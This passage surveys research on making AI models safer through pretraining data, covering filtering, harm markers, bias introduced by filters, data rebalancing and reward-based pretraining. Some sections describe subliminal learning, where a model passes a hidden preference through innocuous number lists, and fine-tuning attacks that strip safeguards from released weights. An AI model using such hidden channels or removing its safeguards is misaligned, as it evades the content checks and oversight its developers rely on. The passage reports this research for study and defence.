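Changing the pretraining data mainly made the models' good behaviour last longer. Before the round of training on mathematics problems, all the models complied with few harmful requests, whatever their pretraining data. Afterwards, the compliance rate of the model pretrained on raw text had nearly quadrupled, even though the problems had nothing to do with safety.

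In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group varied when the added texts appear. Each model trained on safe text only for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of its 600 billion tokens, and on the enriched mixture for the rest. Right after pretraining, the model that never switched to the mixture was the least safe, and those that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest. After the mathematics round, switching at 20% worked best.

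The order changed with harm markers, which are special tokens scattered through harmful training text. The model learns to predict a marker when a passage is turning harmful. While writing, it considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to a marker. Introducing the markers from the start worked best in most tests, probably because the model had longer to learn what they mean.

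Models that switched earlier also saw more of the added text, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Sam and colleagues reply that more added text didn't consistently make models safer. They averaged results over several samples of each model's answers, but this doesn't show how much the results would change if they retrained the models, so the advantage of switching at 20% rather than 0% needs to be replicated.

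### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering has worked much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They tested the models with a public set of questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves.

Their filter works in two stages:

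1. A blocklist of technical terms, which a language model had drawn from about 24,000 scientific papers, picks out documents containing at least two of the terms. More than 90% of documents pass without further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that it judges to be about the dangerous subject.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In one version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In the final training stage, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the blocklist and classifier together removed 5.0%, so the classifier passed nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged.

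The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. On questions where the model couldn't compare a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing subject later. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, and a few hundred steps had been enough to defeat earlier safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened circuit breaking, one of the best of those earlier safeguards, but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

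O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the test questions and papers they used cost their makers more than $200,000.

The filtered models did well on questions about the removed material when they were given a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model that can search the web may therefore find and use what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied abstracts in this way, but combining the abstracts with further training defeated every defence the team tried.

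Teaching the models false biology didn't help and often increased their scores on the real questions. The fake documents may have taught them enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

### Why an attitude is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked for them but not for Maini and colleagues. Scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that is never trained on those documents has no other way to learn them. A tendency to insult people or to go along with harmful requests requires no precise knowledge, so a model can develop it from many kinds of text.

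Filtering is more likely to keep a model from learning rare content than common content. If a laboratory method appears on 40 pages and contempt for some group appears on 2 million, a filter that catches 95% of each leaves 2 pages about the method, perhaps too few to learn from, and 100,000 pages of contempt. In practice, even more contempt would remain, because much of it is a sneer in an otherwise ordinary article, which a classifier is likely to pass. Skewed associations are even harder to filter out, since they can come entirely from harmless items.

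The image experiment fits this account. Training on more unsafe images clearly increased nudity and sexual content, which a model can't generate well without examples. Hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Friedrich and colleagues point out that whether a picture is hateful depends more on its context than on any object in it. Weapons fit the account less well. They are concrete objects and made up 37.5% of the unsafe images, but the 1.2% model generated them only 0.8 points more often than the clean model did.

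O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as speculation, and other differences between the two language studies could account for the results. One gave models a knowledge quiz, and the other tested whether chat models comply with requests. A better test would remove a subject and an attitude from the same data and measure the effect of each removal.

Some material combines specific claims with hostility, such as an antisemitic conspiracy theory that includes names, dates and supposed events. By this account, a filter could stop a model from learning the details of the story, but the hostility would remain in other text.

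### A preference hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning is harder to filter out, because the data contain no trace of the trait the model picks up. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

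Even the most accurate content filter could not have caught this, because a list of three-digit numbers is harmless under any policy. If prejudices spread in the same way, filtering machine-written data by its content would not be enough. Developers would also need to know which model produced the data and what traits that model had.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on a cheap training method called LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights *W₀* alone and trains a small addition:

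*W* = *W₀* + (α ÷ *r*) × *BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the addition can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In one test, the teacher model favoured wolves. The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the team trained all of the student's weights, as developers do in pretraining.

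The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, the student's rate was 50.4% with the system prompt it had seen in training and 12.9% without it. With a different prompt, used in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

Given these results, subliminal learning is unlikely to carry bias from web data into a pretrained model. It could matter more to developers who fine-tune with LoRA on another model's output and keep the same system prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so Nief's team couldn't check whether the same explanation applies.

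### The case against filtering

People who want developers to filter less can make four claims:

1. Filters throw away text that a large model could learn from.
2. Bad text does little damage to a model that is large enough.
3. A model that has seen harmful text is easier to steer away from producing it.
4. Developers will do that steering, and its effects will last.

If all four are true, developers should leave harmful text in the data and correct the model afterwards.

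Results from Mohri and colleagues support the claim that filtering discards useful text. With enough training, their larger models predicted clean text better when trained on unfiltered web pages than on filtered ones. But they tested filters that select good writing, and a filter for harm can be much narrower. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of documents, and the model showed no measurable loss in its other abilities. Separately, filters can remove more of some groups' writing than others'.

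Mohri and colleagues tested how much bad text damages a model by adding pages with the words in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Even strings of random letters did little harm to large models.

They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the data contain *k* separate tasks, some useful and some junk, and the model has a limited capacity *r*. When *r* is smaller than *k*, the tasks compete for capacity and performance suffers. When *r* is at least *k*, the model can learn every task as well as the noise in the data allows, and the junk tasks no longer interfere with the useful ones.

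However, if one of those tasks is writing abuse in the style of a hostile forum, the same proof implies that a large model learns that task perfectly too. The model would then do well on encyclopaedia articles and still produce abuse when a prompt resembles the forum. Mohri and colleagues' tests would not detect this because they didn't cover harmful output. In the image study, such tests would have missed a rise of more than 10 points in unsafe output under adversarial prompts, because picture quality and responses to harmless prompts stayed the same.

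They also expect data to do damage when it contains wrong answers to questions the model will face, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. They found few such errors in web pages about subjects like astronomy and world religions. A stereotype is arguably an error of this type, but they didn't look for stereotypes.

The best evidence that exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of filtered web text from C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several corrections and used Perspective API, an automatic service, to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. These are the scores on prompts about minority groups.

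| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it writes, pushing it away from a direction associated with toxic text. Li and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering disturbs those ideas too. They argue that more toxic examples make the representation more distinct. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text more accurately when its training data included 4chan.

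With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan data became less toxic than the C4 model did with strong steering, and it lost less of its ability to predict ordinary text. With strong steering, the 4chan model scored 2.6, but its predictions became much worse.

This result supports adding toxic text on purpose more than it supports leaving web data unfiltered. The smallest amount of 4chan text the team tried was 5% of the data, and the benefit from steering peaked at about 10%. Hateful text is much rarer in ordinary web data, at about 0.3% of LAION's captions according to one classifier. Nobody has shown that such a small, scattered amount gives a model the same clear internal representation of toxicity. The argument also doesn't extend to images of child abuse, which are illegal to keep.

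The claim that corrections last is the weakest of the four. Without any correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 one, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the steering. Adding 4chan text improved the results of fine-tuning on good answers, one of the most common corrections, by less than 2 points. An early study, *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), found that further training on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote freely, but that some prompts could still lead them to produce toxic text. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, a round of training on school mathematics undid much of the correction.

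Filtering doesn't reliably stop further training from making a model harmful either. When O'Brien's team attacked the *Safety Pretraining* models this way, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones.

The harm markers are a compromise, since the model is trained on harmful text but learns to recognise it as harmful. When Maini and colleagues used the markers throughout pretraining, the model complied with about 8% of harmful requests after the mathematics round, compared with about 30% when they introduced the markers only in later training. The protection still depends on software that checks for markers as the model writes, and someone running a downloaded copy can switch that software off.

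## Whom filters remove, and how data can be rebalanced

A filter that reduces one harm can create another, because the items it removes rarely represent all groups equally. If women appear in sexual photos more often than men do, a filter for sexual photos removes more photos of women, and a model trained on the rest has fewer photos of women to learn from. Developers can respond by loosening the filter or by giving some of the remaining items more weight during training.

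### "A ceo" after filtering

In 2022, OpenAI described how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. It trained classifiers to detect graphic violence and sexual content, and set their thresholds to catch nearly all of it, reasoning that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images contained neither graphic violence nor sexual content.

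To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered version. The copy trained on filtered data produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated almost only men, while the copy trained on the full dataset generated more men than women.

OpenAI suspects two reasons why its filter removed more images of women than of men. Even if the data contain about as many women as men, the women may appear more often in sexualised contexts, and then even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of them. The classifiers may also be biased by how the company defined the categories or built the software, and so flag harmless photos of women too readily. A better classifier would fix only the second problem.

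OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. This confirms that the filters removed women disproportionately, but the difference is too small to explain the "ceo" result by itself. If 30 of every 100 photos of chief executives showed women, removing 14% of the women and 6% of the men would lower the women's share to about 28%. Either the filters removed a much larger share of the women in business photos, or the generator exaggerated a small change in its data. OpenAI does not give the caption counts for "ceo" that would settle this.

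### How the reweighting works

OpenAI illustrates its remedy with cats and dogs. Suppose a dataset has 40 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving 20 cats and 10 dogs. Doubling the training loss for each remaining dog photo restores the balance, because it has much the same effect as including the photo twice.

A real dataset has too many categories to correct by hand, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers drawn from each. Each remaining image then gets the weight

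P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs are half of the unfiltered photos and a third of the filtered ones, so the classifier should give a dog photo a 60% chance of being from the unfiltered set. Its weight is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat photo a weight of 0.75, so each dog photo counts twice as much as each cat photo. This correction doesn't require anyone to notice that the filter removed dog photos disproportionately.

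This classifier has to be fairly crude. Every image that passed the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that had learned exactly what the filter removes would give all those images the same weight, which would not rebalance the data. OpenAI used a simple classifier built on a small CLIP model, which could detect broad categories but not predict the filter's decision on each image.

After further training with these weights, the filtered generator behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts that had shown the problem. In the weighted captions, the drops in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% and −1%, so one word was slightly less common than before filtering and the other slightly more common. It is unclear which was which, because OpenAI lists these figures in an order that conflicts with its earlier ones.

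The method is meant to restore the unfiltered dataset's proportions, so it corrects only the bias that filtering added. A generator that perfectly matched one trained on the unfiltered data would still draw more male chief executives than female ones. The weights also cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly serious material, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. It did this partly to get more training data and partly to reduce the model's bias against generating women.

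OpenAI doesn't report how much difference this made. In an early trial, the people in DALL·E 3's images tended to look white, young and female. The trial covered whatever users asked for, not occupations in particular, so this result doesn't mean the company overcorrected.

Early versions also sometimes produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, including one about a picnic, most noticeably in images of women. The looser filters may have contributed, though OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI relied on later safeguards instead. A classifier checked each finished image, and if it flagged one, the system generated a replacement while steering away from sexual content. On prompts chosen to provoke these unintended images, their rate fell to 0.7%. ChatGPT also rewrote vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

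A company that runs its own model can accept a looser filter than a developer who publishes a model's weights, because the company controls these safeguards.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known case in text is C4, an extract of Common Crawl that Google researchers made for a language model called T5. They removed pages containing any word on a list of mostly sexual terms. According to Deas and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this blocklist removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), citing the same study in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, write that such lists also remove non-pornographic writing by sex educators and by gay and transgender people.

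Deas and colleagues counted documents in C4 with and without the blocklist, and their figures show how large the difference is.

| Documents | Without the blocklist | With it | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Classified as African American Language | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

Explicit song lyrics seem to explain only part of the gap. Nearly 15% of the African American Language documents overlapped with hip-hop lyrics before the blocklist was applied and 12% afterwards, which implies that lyrics made up roughly a fifth of those it removed. That share is probably an underestimate, since no collection of lyrics is complete. The classifier that identified these documents also made many mistakes.

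The blocklist changed both the amount and the kind of African American Language that remained. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but much less prominent afterwards. Some features are more common in certain regions or social classes, so the list may affect some speakers more than others.

The word filter did remove many texts that the study's readers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, but people could get past it by misspelling a listed word or replacing some of its letters with asterisks.

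### Sixteen newer filters

Developers have since turned to trained classifiers and judge models. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters for language, toxicity or quality on web documents in African American Language and in standard English. Thirteen gave the standard English documents better scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing.

This is weaker evidence of prejudice against the dialect than it seems. The team used only documents that its classifier labelled with at least 80% confidence. In C4, most of the documents it labelled as African American Language at that confidence showed no features of the dialect. If the same was true here, the filters may have correctly rejected many of the documents. The African American Language documents were also about a third shorter on average, and the study compared average scores, not how many documents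 each filter would remove at its usual threshold.

In a second test, on texts of known origin, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets and song lyrics. Filters therefore tend to give higher scores to the most authentic examples of African American Language, but few such transcripts are online for a crawler to collect. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

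### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared how different filters affect mentions of people. They first read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no method for removing harmful content from the training data.

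They then tried seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, of about 103,000 documents each. Software found people's names and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to get each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

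| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words, as in C4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Hate classifier from the Dolma dataset | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
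| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The list of sexual words and two of the classifiers removed women at clearly higher rates than men. Part of the reason, as OpenAI suspected for images, is that women appeared more often in sexual contexts. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among Western women in the removed sentences, but it wasn't in their top five before filtering.

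But the effect on the whole dataset is small. Women received 21.5% of all mentions before filtering, and by the study's figures the list of sexual words reduces this to about 21.2%. The last filter in the table, which selects for quality, raises the share to 24.7%. The web's existing imbalance is much larger than anything the harm filters add. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects writing by or about everyone else.

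The two quality filters are also poor substitutes for a harm filter. The one based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, and the one based on Reddit links kept 69%. Even filters designed to find harmful text flag different sentences. The profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the hate classifier did, and the slur list flagged many sentences because they contained "slave" or "married to".

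### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues followed this with a larger audit, and also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students decided whether they would remove each sentence, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged, including a comment on how audiences received a Black woman who sang about sex in the 1970s and a description of how doctors examine warts.

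The team chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, and these are probably harder than typical flagged text, so the figure doesn't mean that filters are wrong 88.5% of the time. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

They also applied a lenient standard. They wanted to remove an advert for webcam sex shows because it treats sex workers as a commodity, but keep an advert for escorts in Hyderabad because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. A developer with a policy against sexual adverts would remove both and count neither removal as a false positive.

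In the audit, automatic systems also flagged mentions of some groups more often than others. The list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, 47.3% of those mentioning men, and 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans.

These percentages are shares of the 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters flagged. When a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, a sexual word is more often the reason. The percentages don't measure how often filters flag sentences about transgender people or any other group, which would require a count of all sentences about that group. The figure for Central Americans is so close to 100% that it may come largely from one type of page, such as pornography sites that use nationalities as search terms.

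### When one tool filters the data and grades the model

Unequal removal is hard to notice if the developer uses the same tool to filter the training data and to test the finished model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, argue that this happened across much of the field with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. They found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that used it to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

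The service flags some harmless text as toxic and misses some hateful text. In Jigsaw's early tests, it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it too often flagged African American English and slurs that gay and transgender people use about themselves, and that it missed hatred expressed without obvious insults.

An example shows how such errors can look like progress. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts in African American Language and 5% of those in standard English. A developer filters with it, so the model trains on less of the dialect, and the dialect's share of the model's output drops from 10% to 2%. If all of the output is harmless, the tool flags

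- 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5% of it without the filter
- 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.3% of it with the filter

Measured toxicity falls by nearly a fifth, although the model wrote nothing toxic in either case. Hateful content that the tool can't detect stays in the training data, and the test also misses it when the model repeats it.

Jigsaw also retrained the service without giving researchers version numbers to cite. When other researchers used a later version to rescore *RealToxicityPrompts*, a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 models on a related test changed too. A developer comparing a new model's score with an older score could therefore have mistaken a change in the service for an improvement in the model.

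Hartmann and colleagues support their argument with earlier studies and didn't train models to measure the loop. At the threshold Stranisci and Hardmeier used, Perspective removed only about 0.1% of mentions of well-known people, with almost no difference between groups. That test didn't cover dialect, where the evidence of bias is stronger, but it suggests that the damage depends heavily on the threshold the developer sets.

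A developer can avoid the loop by grading with a different tool or with human judgments. Friedrich's team, for example, checked LlavaGuard's verdicts with three other classifiers. But the second tool has to be truly independent of the first. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Researchers need a replacement soon because Perspective shuts down on 31 December 2026. Hartmann's team has published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can continue to study it.

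### What image filters do to cultural range

Filters that aren't meant to remove harmful content can also exclude people. Many developers keep only images with English captions, which raises scores on standard tests. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the drawbacks by training models to match images with text. Each model was trained on 10 billion image-caption pairs, using either only English captions or captions from all languages, with the non-English ones translated into English.

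| Test | English only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

The English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower. On household objects, its accuracy was 62.4% for the richest homes and 29.9% for the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points, compared with 27.4 points with translated captions. ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western photos, so a developer who looked only at those two tests would conclude the English filter was an improvement.

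Mixing the two datasets avoided most of the trade-off. A model trained on five parts English data to one part translated data scored 46.4% on landmarks, a gain of 2.6 points, and 70.3% on ImageNet, with almost no loss.

Quality filters may cause a similar loss. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that using CLIP to select well-matched image-text pairs from a collection of 100 billion reduced cultural diversity, even at that scale. The selected pairs all had English captions, so part of the loss may come from the language restriction.

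More raw data helped with rare subjects. A model trained once on 100 billion pairs guessed where photos of household objects came from with 41.7% accuracy, against 35.9% for one trained ten times on 10 billion pairs. But the larger dataset had no effect on how strongly the models associated occupations with men or women. More data adds examples of rare subjects without changing the proportions, so there is little reason to expect it to weaken stereotypes.

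Wang and colleagues also raised the shares of seven languages, including Telugu and Maori, from between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data to 1% each. Pairs in the rarest language therefore appeared about a thousand times as often in training. Results improved for these languages and on the tests of cultural diversity, with little loss elsewhere.

### When equal counts leave a stereotype intact

Rebalancing data is harder for social bias than for languages, because equal numbers aren't enough. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos of women and 1,000 of men.

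| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 180 | 20 |
| Engineers | 20 | 180 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 800 |

The counts are perfectly equal, yet a model trained on these photos would learn that nurses are women and engineers are men. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, separate the two problems with two measures, given here for women and men:

- Representation bias = |women's share of the photos − the target share|
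- Association bias = |P(job | woman) − P(job | man)|

With a target of one half, representation bias here is zero. Association bias is |18% − 2%|, or 16 points, for each job.

Their algorithm, called M4, gives each photo a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is its chance of staying in the dataset. It looks for weights that bring two averages close to zero:

- the average of *q* × (*s* − π), for representation
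- the average of *q* × (*s* − π) × *y*, for each job

*s* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, π is the target share, and *y* is 1 if the photo shows the job and 0 if it doesn't. With π set to ½, each woman shown in the job adds ½ to the sum and each man subtracts ½. For nurses, the sum with every photo kept is 180 × ½ − 20 × ½, or 80. If female nurses get a weight of 1/9, about 20 of them remain and the sum is zero. Doing the same to male engineers makes both biases zero and leaves 840 women and 840 men.

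Rebalancing in this example removes 320 photos, including 160 of the 200 nurses. M4 limits such losses by keeping the weights as close as possible to one overall rate. On Google's web data, where most images show neither a person nor an obvious job, it could meet its targets while keeping 90% of the dataset.

### What balancing changed

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to test the method. They used a classifier to label gender and occupation in the images and searched the captions for words that indicate either. In some runs they also balanced "proxies", such as computers and briefcases, which a model might otherwise use to connect a job with a gender.

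Researchers tested representation bias by showing the models ordinary ImageNet pictures and measuring whether "man" or "woman" got the higher probability. Balancing the data reduced the models' tendency to favour one word over the other, and including proxies reduced it further. The data used last in training mattered most. Using balanced data for only the final 10% of training removed much of this bias, and switching from balanced data back to the original for the final 10% restored much of it.

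Association bias was harder to reduce. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last, so training briefly on balanced data at the end did little. Using proxies made this bias worse, probably because the algorithm couldn't meet so many requirements at once.

In the clearest test, a model was given one photo of a man and one of a woman and picked which person had a particular job. The table shows the largest gap for any job, in percentage points, between how often the model picked the man and how often it picked the woman.

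| Photo collection | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 means picking one gender about 69% of the time. Balancing reduced that to 65%, so most of the stereotype remained. The labels M4 relies on contain mistakes, and a model can learn the same link indirectly, for instance by associating men with machines and machines with cockpits. This test also included proxies, so balancing only gender and jobs might have worked somewhat better.

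Balancing didn't make the models worse at telling men from women. It made them more accurate at naming objects but worse at matching photos with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the removal of photos of people, which are rare in ImageNet but make up more than 40% of COCO. When they used a newer type of model and first discarded poorly matched image-caption pairs, balancing improved every score they report, including ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. Wang and colleagues, many of them the same researchers, later found that discarding poorly matched pairs reduces cultural diversity.

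They conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough, and recommend using it from the start of training alongside other methods. Someone also has to choose the target, which could be an even split of nurses, the split in the real workforce or the split in the raw data. The algorithm works equally well with any of them.

Rebalancing also depends on having good examples to repeat. If a developer weighted the African American Language in C4 ten times as heavily, about half of it would still be text that native speakers judged inauthentic.

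## Using rewards to steer models away from bias and harm

Rewards change how likely a model is to produce particular outputs, while filtering and rebalancing change which examples it trains on. With rewards, a developer can keep a bad example in the data and teach the model a better response to it.

Suppose a forum thread opens with an insult about immigrants and continues in the same tone. If a filter deletes the whole thread, the model doesn't learn to write those insults, but it also isn't trained to continue from such an opening, which any user can type. The alternative is to keep the opening and train the model on a civil continuation.

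Filters work better against rare knowledge than against widespread attitudes, so teaching a model to respond better is most useful against attitudes such as contempt for a group. It is less useful against dangerous knowledge, because a model that has only learned to decline a question still contains the information needed to answer it.

### Marking the bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained language models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of varied public text. They used Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, to estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

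Their most successful method was conditional training:

1. Software puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, depending on its score.
2. The model trains by ordinary next-word prediction, markers included.
3. When someone uses the model, software starts the text with the "good" marker.

The model still learns words and facts from the toxic sentences, but it also learns which marker they follow. The team compared this with filtering and several other methods. One of these multiplies the training signal from each sentence by exp(*R* ÷ β), where *R* is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β sets how strict the method is. When β is 0.5, a sentence that is 90% likely to be toxic counts 17% as much as a harmless one.

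Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of generated text to 0.11%, from 1.41% with ordinary training, and gave the best trade-off between low toxicity and general ability. Models that trained normally at first and got the markers only later stayed more toxic.

Detoxify provided both the reward and the evaluation scores, so these figures may overstate the improvement. The harm markers in *Safety Pretraining* are a later version of the same idea, tested on larger models.

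### Self-improving pretraining, step by step

Researchers at Meta gave a stronger model two jobs, rewriting the training text and judging the student's attempts to continue it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, call the method self-improving pretraining. It works like this:

1. Software splits a stretch of text in two. The last 128 tokens are the suffix, and everything before them is the prefix.
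2. A rewriter reads both parts. It copies a safe suffix unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe continuation. The prefix stays as it was, however unpleasant.
3. The model in training writes its own continuations of the prefix, called rollouts.
4. A judge model scores the candidates, which may include the original suffix, the rewrite and the rollouts.
5. The model updates. In one version, direct preference optimisation, the highest-scoring candidate becomes more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. In another, the model simply trains on the highest-scoring candidate.

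In the safety experiments, a candidate's score is the judge's safety verdict (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe, averaged over five attempts) plus the share of quality comparisons it wins. Training therefore favors a clumsy but safe rollout that loses every comparison, which scores 1, over an unsafe suffix that wins half of them, which scores 0.5.

Early on, the rollouts are poor and the judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge picks rollouts more often.

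"Self-improving" refers to a plan in which each finished model helps train the next. In the safety experiments, the rewriter and judge were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The student was a separate model with 1.4 billion parameters, so unlike a self-evolving model, it didn't reward itself. Meta's team had to train the rewriter specially because the ordinary version refused to rewrite unsafe text.

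The training text was 257,154 especially unsafe samples that the team selected from RedPajama, a public web collection. The table gives the average safety score over five tests. The last column shows how often a grader preferred the model's text to the original 1.4-billion-parameter model's text when the prefixes were ordinary.

| Training | Safety | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 50.0% |
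| Continued: ordinary next-word prediction | 75.5 | 54.5% |
| Continued: rewrites, no judge | 86.5 | 52.7% |
| Continued: judge, original suffix and 16 rollouts | 91.1 | 73.6% |
| Continued: one rollout, no judge | 99.5 | 2.0% |
| From scratch: ordinary next-word prediction | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| From scratch: rewrites, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| From scratch: judge, rewrite and one rollout | 97.5 | 32.4% |

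Tan and colleagues report a relative gain of 18.5% for continued pretraining, where the share of safe output rose from 76.9% to 91.1%, and 14.4% for pretraining from scratch, where it rose from 85.2% to 97.5%. Unsafe output fell more in pretraining from scratch, by 83%, than in continued pretraining, where it fell by about 61%.

In training from scratch, rewrites alone brought the safety score to 96.7. Adding the judge raised it by less than a point but made the text far better. In continued pretraining, the best result used no rewrites, and adding them to the candidates lowered the score to 88.9.

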